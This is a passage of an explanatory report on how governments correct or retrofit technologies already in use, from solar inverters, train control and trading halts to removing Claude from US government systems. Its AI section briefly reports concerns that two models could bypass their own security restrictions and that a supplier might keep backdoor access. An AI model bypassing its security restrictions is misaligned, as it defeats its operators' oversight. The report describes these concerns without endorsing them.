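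Early warnings are easy to recognise afterwards, but an official in 1922 would have received warnings about many substances, some of them wrong. Before publishing the 2001 report, the agency asked industry for examples of governments taking precautions against a danger that turned out not to exist, but received no suitable ones.

Hansen and Tickner searched more thoroughly in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the agency's second report. They found 88 cases that critics had called false alarms, but counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had regulated the risk and later evidence showed, with at least 67% confidence, that the risk wasn't real. Four cases qualified: the 1976 US response to swine flu, which caused some deaths, and restrictions related to saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize.

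About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real dangers. Critics had dismissed acid rain, for instance, but a US government research programme found that it had damaged high-altitude forests. In another third, the evidence was still unsettled. Most of the rest were alarms that no government had acted on, trade-offs between two risks, or cases where the critics had defined the risk too narrowly.

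Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their count shows that critics often misuse the label "false alarm", but it can't show how often precaution is mistaken. That would require a sample of all precautionary rules, and they counted only those that someone had complained about. Their definition also excludes rules that address a real but tiny risk at great expense, which was the judges' objection in the asbestos case. Some of the cases they left unsettled may also be reclassified. One was whether mobile phones cause brain cancer, and a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found that they probably don't.

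### Why some risks are easier to manage

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson, an American professor of environmental law, tries to explain why Collingridge's dilemma is severe in some cases and mild in others. He looks separately at how well people understand a risk and how much power they have to control it. He thinks rich democracies have managed three kinds of risk fairly well.

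- **Familiar mechanisms.** A new factory process may still emit a known pollutant, and chemistry doesn't change because the process is new. Supporters of regulation often lose the first round or two, then win as the harm grows and cleaner methods improve.
- **Precaution built into equipment and routines.** Nuclear power, aviation and large electricity grids can fail in ways that nobody fully understands, but a limited number of competent organisations run them with several layers of protection, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety in principle.
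- **Risks from research itself.** Scientists paused some early genetic engineering experiments in the 1970s while they assessed the danger. Public funding and small professional communities make this kind of control easier.

He thinks three other kinds have gone worse.

- **Newly found mechanisms.** Smog from car exhaust and ozone loss from CFCs both involved established products that people had thought safe in that respect. Genuine scientific doubt then mixed with the arguments of companies that had a lot to lose.
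- **Effects that depend on social response.** The harm a smartphone does to road safety depends on what drivers do with it, so regulators have to control behaviour as well as the product.
- **Loosely defined technologies.** A single name such as nanotechnology covers many different activities, so a rule written for the name can miss the dangerous ones and catch harmless ones. Parson puts AI on this list.

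The three withdrawals above don't follow Parson's pattern very closely. CFCs pose a type of risk he considers difficult, yet governments acted on them much faster than on lead or asbestos, whose basic dangers had been known for longer. He could fairly answer that the harm from small doses of lead was also a new discovery. But the number of producers, the price of a substitute and the legal burden of proof seem to explain as much of the difference as the type of risk does. Parson doesn't claim that his six types cover every risk or are sharply distinct.

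His confidence that regulation can catch up with a growing harm also depends on nature not collapsing suddenly in the meantime. Interlinked infrastructure may collapse suddenly, as the network did in the model described earlier.

Parson is also cautious about good records where disasters are rare. A technology with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year would have a 67% chance (0.99^40) of getting through 40 years without one, and a technology ten times safer would have a 96% chance. Forty years without a catastrophe therefore do little to show which of the two we have. Parson accepts that the research risks in particular may have turned out well through luck. He thinks nuclear power and aviation provide better evidence because their operators also learn from many small failures.

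His count of about 50 deaths from the evacuation after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident is too low. Local authorities have since attributed more than 2,000 deaths in the prefecture to indirect effects of the disaster, including the evacuation. The response to the radiation, which itself probably killed very few people, caused many deaths, so the accident is another example of a second-order consequence.

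### What a few cases can support

Leaded petrol, CFCs and asbestos show that established technologies can be withdrawn, but not how often governments succeed. The European Environment Agency chose its 14 case studies because harm had occurred, so they include many ignored warnings and few that officials heeded in time. Histories of successful bans have the opposite bias. Researchers may never write a case study of a technology that people quietly abandoned before it spread.

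The three cases also all involved substances, which probably made them easier. Inspectors could measure each substance, and a replacement could do nearly the same job. Where a technology has changed how people work, a substitute may not restore the earlier way of working.

Broader studies address somewhat different questions. *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), by Jonathan Wiener and colleagues, compared American and European regulation, in part by using a random sample of 100 risks from a list of nearly 3,000 to avoid selecting only famous cases. It found little overall difference in how cautious the two were, but it measured how strict the rules were, not whether they got rid of anything.

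In *Historical precedents and feasibility of rapid coal and gas decline required for the 1.5°C target* (2021), Vinichenko, Cherp and Jewell collected 147 cases in which countries or regions reduced their use of a fossil fuel or pledged to. In large economies, the fastest declines came when governments feared for the security of their oil supply and replaced oil with coal, gas or nuclear power. As with leaded petrol, a working substitute was available to serve the same purpose.

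There seems to be no comparable count for technologies in general. A study would need to start from a list of widely used technologies that governments tried to restrict, and record the failures as carefully as the successes. Without one, the delays in the table are better read as examples of what can happen than as estimates of how long the next correction will take.

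## What happened when safeguards were added to infrastructure already running?

When infrastructure in use turns out to have a dangerous fault, governments usually keep it running and order a retrofit, because withdrawing a technology is a drastic step. Five retrofits, on power grids, railways, phone networks and stock exchanges, took from a month to more than 13 years. The difference had little to do with the number of machines. Germany refitted about 200,000 solar plants in two years, while American regulators took seven years just to order binding rules for a similar fault in far fewer plants.

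### Germany's 50.2 hertz problem

Europe's grid runs at 50 hertz. German technical rules from 2005 required small solar plants to disconnect if surplus power pushed the frequency up to 50.2 hertz. This requirement was harmless while solar was rare, since losing a few plants helps bring the frequency back down.

FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011), a presentation from a German technical body for electricity networks, counts about 315,000 plants larger than 10 kilowatts that had started up since September 2005. Together they could produce about 9 gigawatts (GW), and they could all disconnect at once if the frequency reached 50.2 hertz on a sunny day. The European grid's reserves could make up for a loss of only 3 GW, according to BMWi's *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from the German economics ministry. A larger loss could lower the frequency enough to cause a blackout.

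The fault was in a setting in each plant's inverter, which turns the panels' direct current into the grid's alternating current. FNN considered making inverters reduce their output gradually as the frequency rose, or giving different types of inverter different shut-off points. If the shut-off points of the 9 GW were spread evenly between 50.3 and 51.5 hertz, a rise to 50.4 hertz would disconnect only about 0.75 GW, which the reserves could easily cover.

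According to ECOLEX's *System Stability Network Ordinance* (2012), an ordinance that took effect in July 2012 made distribution grid operators responsible for the work. Plant owners had to cooperate, but the grid operators paid the cost, which they could pass on to electricity customers. The consultancy Ecofys had estimated the total at roughly €65 million to €175 million, or about €200 to €550 per plant. The ordinance exempted plants of 10 kilowatts or less, so technicians did not have to visit most houses with solar roofs.

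The work still ran late. Grid operators were supposed to finish refitting some 90,000 medium-sized plants by May 2014, but they had to coordinate with owners, installers and inverter manufacturers. By that August they had refitted about 200,000 plants in all, pv magazine (2014) reported. The solar industry has since said that every plant the ordinance covered has been refitted, according to pv Europe. The total number of plants is uncertain, because NS Energy gives about 400,000 instead of 315,000.

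Engineers also found the opposite fault in other small generators, which disconnected if the frequency fell to 49.5 hertz. These disconnections would make a power shortage worse. Germany commissioned a study of the problem in 2012 and later extended the retrofit to those generators.

### Solar farms and the Blue Cut fire

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire broke out in a mountain pass in Southern California, next to a corridor with five high-voltage lines. The fire caused short circuits on the lines, and about 1,200 megawatts of solar power stopped reaching the grid, according to Troutman Energy Report. The solar farms' own inverters had stopped supplying power, even though no short circuit had cut the farms off.

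NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) analyses the loss of solar generation during the Bluecut fire. The event involved 26 solar developments and inverters from ten manufacturers, according to NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018). ESIG's *The Bluecut Fire and the Inadvertent Loss of 1200 MW* attributes the loss to some inverters reacting to false frequency readings and others stopping because the voltage was outside 90% to 110% of normal.

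The false readings came from measuring frequency over too short a period. At 60 hertz, one cycle of the voltage wave lasts 16.7 milliseconds. A short circuit can distort the wave so that one cycle seems to last 17.5 milliseconds, and an inverter that measures only that cycle calculates a frequency of 57.1 hertz. If the grid's frequency really were that low, it would be an emergency. An inverter that waits a few seconds before acting would measure a normal frequency.

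NERC recommended new settings and issued an alert. In October 2017, another fire in the region interrupted about 900 MW of solar power (NERC, *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report*, 2018). This time no inverter reacted to a false frequency reading, so that part of the repair had worked, but many still stopped when the voltage dipped.

Similar losses followed elsewhere. NERC (2021) reported that Texas lost more than 1,100 MW of solar power in May 2021, some of it up to 200 miles from the original fault. After another widespread loss in southwestern Utah in April 2023, NERC (2023) again urged the industry to act before the next one. It couldn't require action through these alerts because, like its later ones about data centres, they weren't binding.

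In October 2023, FERC's Order 901 required NERC to write mandatory standards for solar, wind and battery plants. NERC had to submit them in stages by November 2026, and all must be in force by 2030, more than 13 years after the fire. The ride-through standard lets owners of older plants seek exemptions if their hardware can't comply, so some of the equipment that prompted the rule may never meet it.

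### Positive train control

In September 2008, a commuter train near Los Angeles passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Within weeks, Congress ordered railroads to install positive train control on many of their main lines by the end of 2015. In this system, a computer on the locomotive tracks the train's position, receives signals and speed limits by radio, works out the distance needed to stop, and automatically slows or stops the train if the driver doesn't brake in time.

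Railroads couldn't get the benefit of positive train control by installing it one locomotive at a time. The trackside equipment, radios, central computers and locomotives all had to work together, and American trains often run on other companies' tracks. The Amtrak Office of Inspector General's *Amtrak Expects Positive Train Control will be Interoperable with Other Railroads* (2020) notes that Amtrak alone used three different systems because it runs on different networks.

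According to ENR, the railroads told Congress that the technology wasn't fully developed, and Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018. The railroads also faced non-technical obstacles. In 2013, the telecoms regulator stopped them from putting up thousands of radio antennas until it had decided how to review the antennas' effects on historic and tribal sites.

Only four railroads had finished installing positive train control by the end of 2018, according to GAO. Most of the others qualified for a two-year extension. A year later, more than three-quarters of the 42 railroads were in advanced testing or had the system working on their own tracks, but GAO warned that tight schedules made problems with software and suppliers more serious. On 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the system was running on all 57,536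 required route miles.

While railroads were still installing positive train control, a derailment in Philadelphia killed eight people in 2015, and one in Washington State killed three in 2017. Federal investigators concluded that the system would have prevented both.

Freight railroads spent about $11.5 billion, according to their trade association, not counting spending by passenger operators. In 2010, federal officials had estimated costs of up to $13.2 billion over 20 years and safety benefits of less than $700 million. On those figures, the same money could probably have saved more lives elsewhere, but the law required the agency to go ahead.

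### Removing Huawei, and the August 2026 grid order

Officials in the United States and Britain feared that China could use Huawei equipment already in their mobile networks to spy on the networks or disrupt them. The concern was about future risk, so correcting a setting could not resolve it, and the remedy was to remove working equipment.

In the United States, many of the affected companies were small rural carriers that had bought Huawei equipment because it was cheap. Congress created a programme in 2020 to pay for replacements and gave it $1.9 billion. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) then approved $4.98 billion in costs, so it could pay only about 40% of each claim. Some carriers couldn't afford the rest, and the FCC warned that parts of their networks might shut down, including the only mobile service in some areas. Congress let the agency borrow the missing $3.08 billion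 in December 2024.

Britain gave its operators more time to replace Huawei equipment but made them pay for it. It banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after 2020 and ordered the existing equipment out by the end of 2027, so operators could replace some of it as it aged. The government still expected the decision, together with earlier restrictions, to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. The decision also left Britain depending largely on two suppliers, Nokia and Ericsson, which increases the risk of a common-cause failure.

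The American grid may be the next running system to get new safeguards. They would come from *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 26 August as Executive Order 14421. The order allows the Secretary of Energy to block purchases of grid equipment linked to certain foreign governments if the purchases pose serious security risks. The equipment includes transformers, protective relays, industrial control systems and inverters, and officials can also consider software and remote access.

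The order also covers equipment that utilities installed before it was issued, and the law firm Pillsbury warns clients that existing equipment is "not fully grandfathered". The secretary may require owners to identify or monitor this equipment. The secretary may also require them to isolate, disconnect, replace or remove it, but must first consider reliability, continuity of service and whether secure replacements exist. Compliance can be phased in. Implementing rules are due by 24 December 2026.

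Two lessons from the Huawei programme seem to apply. The order provides no money for replacements, which may also be hard to get. RAND ranks large power transformers and circuit breakers among the transmission components with the most vulnerable supply chains.

Owners also have a reason to delay replacing a working transformer, since the next government could drop the requirement. According to SecurityWeek, Trump issued a similar order in 2020 that led to a ban aimed at Chinese-linked suppliers, but the ban was revoked after the Biden administration reviewed it.

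### Trading halts

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes. The prices of more than 300 securities moved by over 60%, according to Financial Advisor. In June, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved a trial of automatic trading halts for individual stocks. The SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* describes a more refined version that the commission approved on 31 May 2012. Under it, exchanges set a band around a stock's recent average price. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes so that buyers and sellers can reconsider.

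The new safeguard's hardest early test came on Monday, 24 August 2015, which the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) examines. Prices fell steeply as the market opened, and trading halted 1,278 times. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of those halts were in 327 exchange-traded products. These are mainly funds whose shares trade like a company's, at a price that normally stays close to the value of what the fund owns. The affected products halted more than three times each on average, and 80% of all exchange-traded products never halted.

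One reason for the repeated halts was a second safeguard, a price limit on the auctions that the exchange NYSE Arca held to restart trading. For securities above $50, the auction price could move no more than 1% from the last sale. Suppose a fund owns shares worth $100 but its own price has fallen to $70. It can't reopen above $70.70. Buyers who know what the fund is worth then push its price to the top of the new trading band, and trading halts again. SEC staff found that the auction limits slowed the recovery and may have caused more halts. NYSE Arca said in the Federal Register (2015) that the limits were too narrow.

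Another safeguard, a 15-minute pause in all American stock trading, wasn't triggered. It takes effect if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls by 7%. The index fell by 5.2% that morning, while the shares in it fell by about 8% based on live prices, because many stocks on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) opened late. By 9:35, five minutes after the market opened, the exchange had opened only 38% of its stocks in the index. The index still used Friday's closing prices for the rest, according to the part of the SEC note that Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints. The exchange opened stocks partly by hand on volatile days as a precaution, and the delay may have kept the market-wide pause from triggering.

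The halts didn't start the fall and don't explain all of the disorder. Many investors had placed orders to sell at any price, and there were far fewer offers to buy than usual. A fund tracking Nasdaq stocks also fell sharply, even though those stocks opened on time.

Regulators repaired the safeguard fairly quickly. In January 2017, 17 months after the disturbance, the SEC approved a new way to reopen trading (Federal Register, 2017). A pause now generally lasts until the stock's main exchange reopens trading, and that exchange can widen the price range of the reopening auction if buy and sell orders don't match.

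Researchers disagree about whether halts calm markets:

- Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How effective are trading pauses?*, studied Nasdaq and found that pauses help traders work out a fair price but make prices more volatile afterwards. The mere possibility of a pause also changes how people trade.
- Kasahara and Yamada, in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, found less volatility after pauses on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, because traders use the time to place orders that pull the price back.
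- *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (2020), a working paper from the EU's markets regulator, used a sample of 10,000 financial instruments in 2016. Volatility fell after a halt, but the gap between buying and selling prices widened. When the main exchange halted a stock, trading on other exchanges nearly dried up as well, even though they stayed open.

The rules differ between these markets, so the results may all be correct. They suggest that the details of a halt matter at least as much as having one.

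### What the quicker retrofits had in common

| Retrofit | Hidden fault | Who had to act | Time | Cost | New problem or gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German solar | Plants all disconnect at 50.2 hertz | Distribution grid operators | Study in 2011; about 200,000 plants done by August 2014 | Estimated €65–175 million, passed on to customers | Similar fault at 49.5 hertz |
| American solar | Inverters stop during brief faults | Owners of solar farms | 2016 to 2030 | Falls on owners | Exemptions for older hardware |
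| Positive train control | Nothing stops a train if its crew makes a mistake | 42 railroads | 2008 to 2020 | About $11.5 billion for freight railroads alone | Software and supplier problems |
| Huawei removal | Suspected risk of foreign interference | Phone companies | From 2020; British deadline at the end of 2027 | $4.98 billion approved in the US; up to £2 billion expected in the UK | Fewer suppliers |
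| Trading halts | Prices can collapse within minutes | Stock exchanges | First version in about a month; current version approved in 2012 | Falls on exchanges and brokers | Repeated halts in 2015 |

The two solar cases are the most useful to compare because in both, inverters disconnected when the grid needed them, and in many plants a change of settings was enough to fix it. Germany had many more plants to visit, but within about a year of the 2011 study it had made the work a legal duty, named who would do it and set out how to pay for it. In the United States, NERC had identified the fault by June 2017 and told owners how to fix it, but for years nobody had to follow its advice.

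The comparison is imperfect because Germany had one frequency to correct, while American inverters stopped for several reasons, and fixing one exposed others. New solar farms also kept opening, so the American job grew.

Within weeks, Congress required railroads to install positive train control, and it was clear that they had to pay for it. The legal duty was not enough, because the technology wasn't ready and no railroad could finish the work alone. A German inverter, by contrast, became safer as soon as a technician changed its settings, even if nearby inverters had not been changed. The American programme to replace Huawei equipment had a known task and a legal duty but lacked most of the money.

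The trading halts were installed fastest. A few exchanges had to change software they already controlled, under a regulator with power over all of them. This resembles Parson's observation that risks are easier to manage when a limited number of competent organisations run the equipment. But the halts had the clearest side effect, which regulators discovered only when several safeguards were tested at once during a bad morning in the markets. Quick installation leaves less time to find such interactions, so a fast retrofit needs a scheduled review.

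Five cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, but they suggest a way to judge the schedule of a proposed retrofit. A few years is plausible if the fault is known, each site can be fixed separately, and it is settled who must do the work and who must pay for it. If any of these conditions is missing, the official deadline is probably optimistic.

### Do regulators overestimate the cost?

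Companies facing a retrofit often say it will cost too much, and supporters of regulation often reply that such forecasts prove too high. There is some support for both claims in the record.

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compared regulators' advance estimates of the cost of 25 rules with later studies of what the rules had cost. Most were American environmental or workplace safety rules. The paper counted an estimate as accurate if the actual cost was within 25% of it or within its stated margin of error. The estimate of total cost was too high for 12 rules, accurate for five and too low for two. There wasn't enough good evidence to judge the other six.

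New methods explain some of the overestimates. Regulators expected a limit on one chemical residue to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but farmers adapted and destroyed only three. Equipment for removing sulphur from power-station smoke also worked better than planners assumed.

Other rules cost less than forecast because they achieved less than expected. Companies spent far below the forecast on a 1976 standard for coke ovens, mainly because many didn't fully comply. For rules from the two main American agencies in the sample, forecasts of the cost per unit of reduction in pollution or exposure were too low about as often as they were too high. A cheap retrofit is not necessarily a success, because owners may have skipped part of the work.

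The American programme for inspecting cars already on the road is the rule in the sample that most resembles a retrofit. Repairs cost slightly more and cut pollution much less than expected.

The pattern is weaker in some later reviews. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) is an expanded version of their study and covers 28 rules. In *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011), Simpson, an economist at the US Environmental Protection Agency, reports that the expanded study found 15 estimates too high, 11 accurate and three too low, although those figures add up to 29. Simpson also summarises three other reviews: one by the White House budget office in 2005, one by MacLeod and colleagues in Britain in 2006, and one by Oosterhuis and colleagues in the EU the same year.

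| Review | Rules compared | Too high | About right | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House budget office | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| MacLeod and colleagues | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Oosterhuis and colleagues | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The samples overlap, since the budget office took nine of its cases from Harrington and colleagues. They are also not random, because researchers used whichever rules somebody had gone back to study.

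Simpson also shows that most estimates can be too high without any bias. Suppose a retrofit has an 80% chance of costing $50 million and a 20% chance of costing $300 million. The expected cost is $100 million (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 300). A forecast of $100 million is right on average, even though it will be too high four times out of five. Averaging the ratio of forecast to actual cost is misleading for a similar reason. Here the average is about 1.67, despite the forecast being unbiased.

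He therefore tested for bias another way, by checking whether forecasts matched later costs on average across 18 pairs. He couldn't rule out that the forecasts were unbiased, but with so few pairs he could easily have missed a moderate bias. His more useful conclusion is that individual estimates were often far off, whatever the average bias.

Whether a retrofit to infrastructure would follow the same pattern probably depends partly on who pays. Harrington and colleagues point out that governments usually underestimate the cost of what they buy themselves, such as weapons or railways, because the agency and its contractors both want the project to go ahead. A regulated company has the opposite interest and complains if the estimate is too low. The American Huawei programme was publicly funded, and its first budget covered less than half of the approved costs. Positive train control was privately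 funded, but its cost figures are hard to compare because the 2010 forecast included 20 years of operation, while the railroads' figure mostly covers installation.

Advance cost estimates also usually leave out disrupted production and managers' time, according to Harrington and colleagues. Those costs may be small for a factory that can shut for a weekend, but they are likely to be larger for a railway or power grid that must keep running during the work. An estimate could therefore overstate the cost of the equipment and still understate the total.

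It would therefore be more useful to give each forecast as a range and keep a reserve fund. Lowering every forecast because regulators supposedly exaggerate would be a mistake. With a reserve, the FCC might not have had to tell rural carriers in 2022 that it could pay only 40 cents on the dollar.

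## Is AI easier or harder to correct after deployment than earlier technologies?

An AI model is usually easier to replace than a railway signal or a boiler because it is software. But it is often harder to find out what is wrong with a model, show that a new version is better, or manage without one in the meantime. The table compares AI with earlier technologies that governments have had to correct.

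| Feature | Earlier technology | AI in infrastructure | Effect on correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering a fix | Technicians adjusted German solar plants one by one | Suppliers can send new software over a network | Easier, but a bad update spreads just as fast |
| Suppliers | A few companies made most CFCs | A few companies make the leading language models | Easier to regulate, but customers share faults |
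| Records | Few workers had records of the asbestos they breathed | Software can log every input and output | Easier |
| Adoption | Leaded petrol spread almost everywhere before governments limited it | Slow in physical control, faster in analysis and office work | Easier where adoption is slow |
| Finding the cause | Engineers could read "50.2 hertz" in the technical rules | Nobody can read a large model's behaviour from its code | Harder |
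| Range of uses | Lead additives did one main job | One model can write code, summarise documents and analyse images | Harder |
| Human skill | Drivers needed no new skill to use unleaded petrol | Staff may lose the skill to work without AI | Harder |

### Fixing software from a distance

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because their driver-assistance system did too little to keep drivers paying attention. The company sent new software to the cars remotely, so owners didn't have to visit a garage. Germany's solar retrofit, by contrast, took two years to reach a tenth as many machines. But four months after the recall, the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into whether the update had worked, partly because updated cars were still crashing.

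The controllers in a power station are harder to reach remotely than a car. Operators often keep them off the internet, and CISA and ASD's ACSC advise against giving outside AI a standing connection into a plant. This isolation slows repairs, but it protects the plant from a supplier's mistakes, such as the faulty file behind Cloudflare's outage.

The same trade-off came up in a 2026 court case over Claude, a family of language models made by the American company Anthropic. The government argued that Anthropic might keep backdoor access to models running in national security systems. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, the judge found that it had no such access. A customer in that position doesn't have to worry about surprise updates, but also can't count on the supplier to repair a fault quickly.

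### A few suppliers

Regulators find it easier to deal with a handful of companies than with thousands of users. In June 2026, the Trump administration put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing a danger that the models could bypass their own security restrictions. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* reports that the two sides agreed on guardrails a few weeks later and the administration lifted the controls. By contrast, American regulators took seven years just to order binding rules for solar inverters, which came from many manufacturers and belonged to many owners.

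According to *The Invisible Backbone*, a 2026 paper from the American advocacy group ARI, a handful of companies build the foundation models that other sectors depend on, so a weakness in one model can spread to all the software built on it. Models from different suppliers also tend to make some of the same mistakes.

The government has this leverage mainly over models that suppliers run on their own computers. If a company publishes a model for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies. Regulators have the least leverage over the AI closest to pumps and breakers, because many of those predictive models come from industrial vendors or from operators who train their own.

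### Good records, unclear causes

An operator can log a model's inputs, version and recommendations, along with what staff did next. Engineers can also run last year's logged sensor readings through a replacement model to see where its recommendations would have differed, a test that few earlier technologies allowed.

However, the test can't check the new model's predictions for equipment that has already been replaced. Suppose the old model flagged 100 of a utility's 1,000 transformers and the utility replaced them all. The log can show whether the new model would have caught the failures among the other 900, but not whether it would be right to leave some of the 100 in place, because nobody knows which of them would have failed.

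Finding the cause of a fault in an AI system is also much harder than recording its effects. In conventional control software, an engineer can look for the rule that disconnects a machine at a certain frequency and change it. A large neural network has no such rule in its code, because training spreads what the network learns across billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers can retrain the model to correct one behaviour, but this may alter others that depend on the same numbers, so they have to repeat their tests. Some predictive models, such as a regression with five inputs, are simple enough to inspect.

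In the Anthropic case, government lawyers also raised the problem of opacity. They told the court that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon couldn't assess Claude as it would hardware, according to International Business Times' *Judge Rules Pentagon Illegally Punished AI Firm Anthropic in Retaliation*. The lawyers had a reason to stress this problem, since they were defending a decision to exclude Claude. The judge also called Claude a "black box" but found it no riskier than other black-box models. If she is right, switching suppliers doesn't solve the problem of opacity.

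### Do operators adopt AI slowly?

Slow adoption would make Collingridge's dilemma milder, because a fault found when 5% of plants use a model is much easier to correct than one found when 95% do. The best-known case for expecting slow adoption is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

They separate four stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces new AI methods, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is one person's or organisation's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which can require changes to organisations, social norms and laws. Invention can therefore advance quickly while diffusion takes decades. Electric power, for example, barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station.

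Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption of AI is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, because good results in testing often don't carry over to real use. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It did well in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and produced many false alarms.

The evidence on adoption up to 2026, including the surveys of water utilities described earlier, partly supports them. ARI cites a 2025 study in which 60% of organisations had evaluated generative AI built for business use, but only 5% had put it into production. In the same study, 40% had deployed general tools such as ChatGPT for individual staff, so people may come to rely on AI well before their employer puts it into a core process.

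The American military is the clearest exception, because it adopted AI quickly for work in which lives were at stake. It began using Claude in 2024, and by 2026 officials were using it in operations against Iran, including to help identify possible targets. In January 2026, according to ARI, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't fully do what people intend.

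Even there, adoption was uneven. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who said Claude on a home computer did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The department's own AI platform didn't let staff build agents or connect it to their email.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim therefore seems right, so far, for AI that controls physical equipment, but not for AI that advises people on dangerous decisions. Even a critical reply, *AI is not normal technology*, grants that they make good points about slow diffusion in safety-critical fields, though it objects to calling something so transformative "normal". Adoption rates can also understate exposure to AI, because a utility that has adopted no AI may still run software that AI helped to write. ARI cites a survey in which 51% of professional developers used AI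 tools daily.

### Losing the skill to work without AI

A fix that takes a month is only practical if the operator can work without the model for that long. In 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* published a study of how AI assistance affects skilled people. Four Polish medical centres had introduced AI that points out polyps, bowel growths that can become cancerous. Doctors used it in some colonoscopies but not others.

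The researchers looked only at procedures done without AI, comparing the three months before the centres introduced it with the three months after. Although the doctors were experienced, they found precancerous growths in a smaller share of patients in the later period.

The study was observational, so it can't show that AI caused the decline. The two periods involved different patients, and something else, such as the doctors' workload, may have changed at the same time. The study also didn't measure skill directly. Doctors who had got used to prompts may have looked less carefully, which might be easier to reverse than a real loss of ability.

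Control room operators could lose more or less skill than doctors. Doctors may perform several colonoscopies a day, which gives them regular practice and lets researchers detect a decline. Grid operators may go years without facing a serious fault, so their skill could fade without anyone noticing until it was needed.

Workers can also retain the skills to do without AI. When the Pentagon began removing Claude, some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel, according to Air Force Times. The work was slower, but they could still do it after no more than two years of using AI. Managers can make such a return harder by requiring AI use. One official told Vincent that the official's team isn't allowed to bring in any work that they haven't run through AI at least once.

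### Taking Claude out of the US government

The US government's removal of Claude is the closest thing yet to a full-scale test of taking out an embedded model. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic had refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told most federal agencies to stop using the company's AI immediately. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech over AI safety* reports that he gave the Pentagon six months because military platforms already relied on it. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, to stop defence contractors from using Claude in military work.

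Civilian agencies had less to undo. FedScoop reported that the Commerce Department used Claude for analytical reports and charts, and that Idaho National Laboratory was testing it for coding. The Treasury, the State Department, and Health and Human Services soon confirmed that they would stop using Claude, according to Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive* (2026). The government's central purchasing agency also dropped Anthropic from its list of approved suppliers, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). Some agencies took only temporary measures or never acted on the ban.

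Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the contractor Lockheed Martin said it expected "minimal impacts" because none of its work depended on a single supplier of language models.

The Pentagon took longer. On 10 September, its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. On 5 October, just over seven months after the order and more than five weeks after the deadline, the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

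*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report reprinted by MyJoyOnline, says the reason for the delay is unclear. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown researcher and former defence official, thinks the delay shows that such tools "are not just plug and play". Integration was probably part of the reason, but the United States also went to war with Iran the day after the order, which was a reason to keep a working tool. A court then blocked the ban in March, which eased the legal pressure. The Pentagon continued the removal anyway, and in July its lawyer gave 30 September as the target, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic wins court challenge to US supply chain risk label*.

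Accounts also differ on how far the removal had gone by September. Michael said that Maven, the military's main platform for organising intelligence, had switched to other models "months ago". The BBC's sources said that Claude was still part of Maven and that the department was using it as late as the week before the October announcement. Michael had a reason to report success and most of the sources were anonymous, so it is hard to know who was right. The evidence that the removal is complete comes from the Pentagon's own statement.

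The courts disagreed about whether the government had acted lawfully. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California permanently blocked the ban and the risk label, finding that they unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising the government. She said the Pentagon could still choose another supplier. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the label by two votes to one, as MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk* explains. The label rested on two laws, and the appeals court was reviewing a different one from Judge Lin.

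Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the rehearing.

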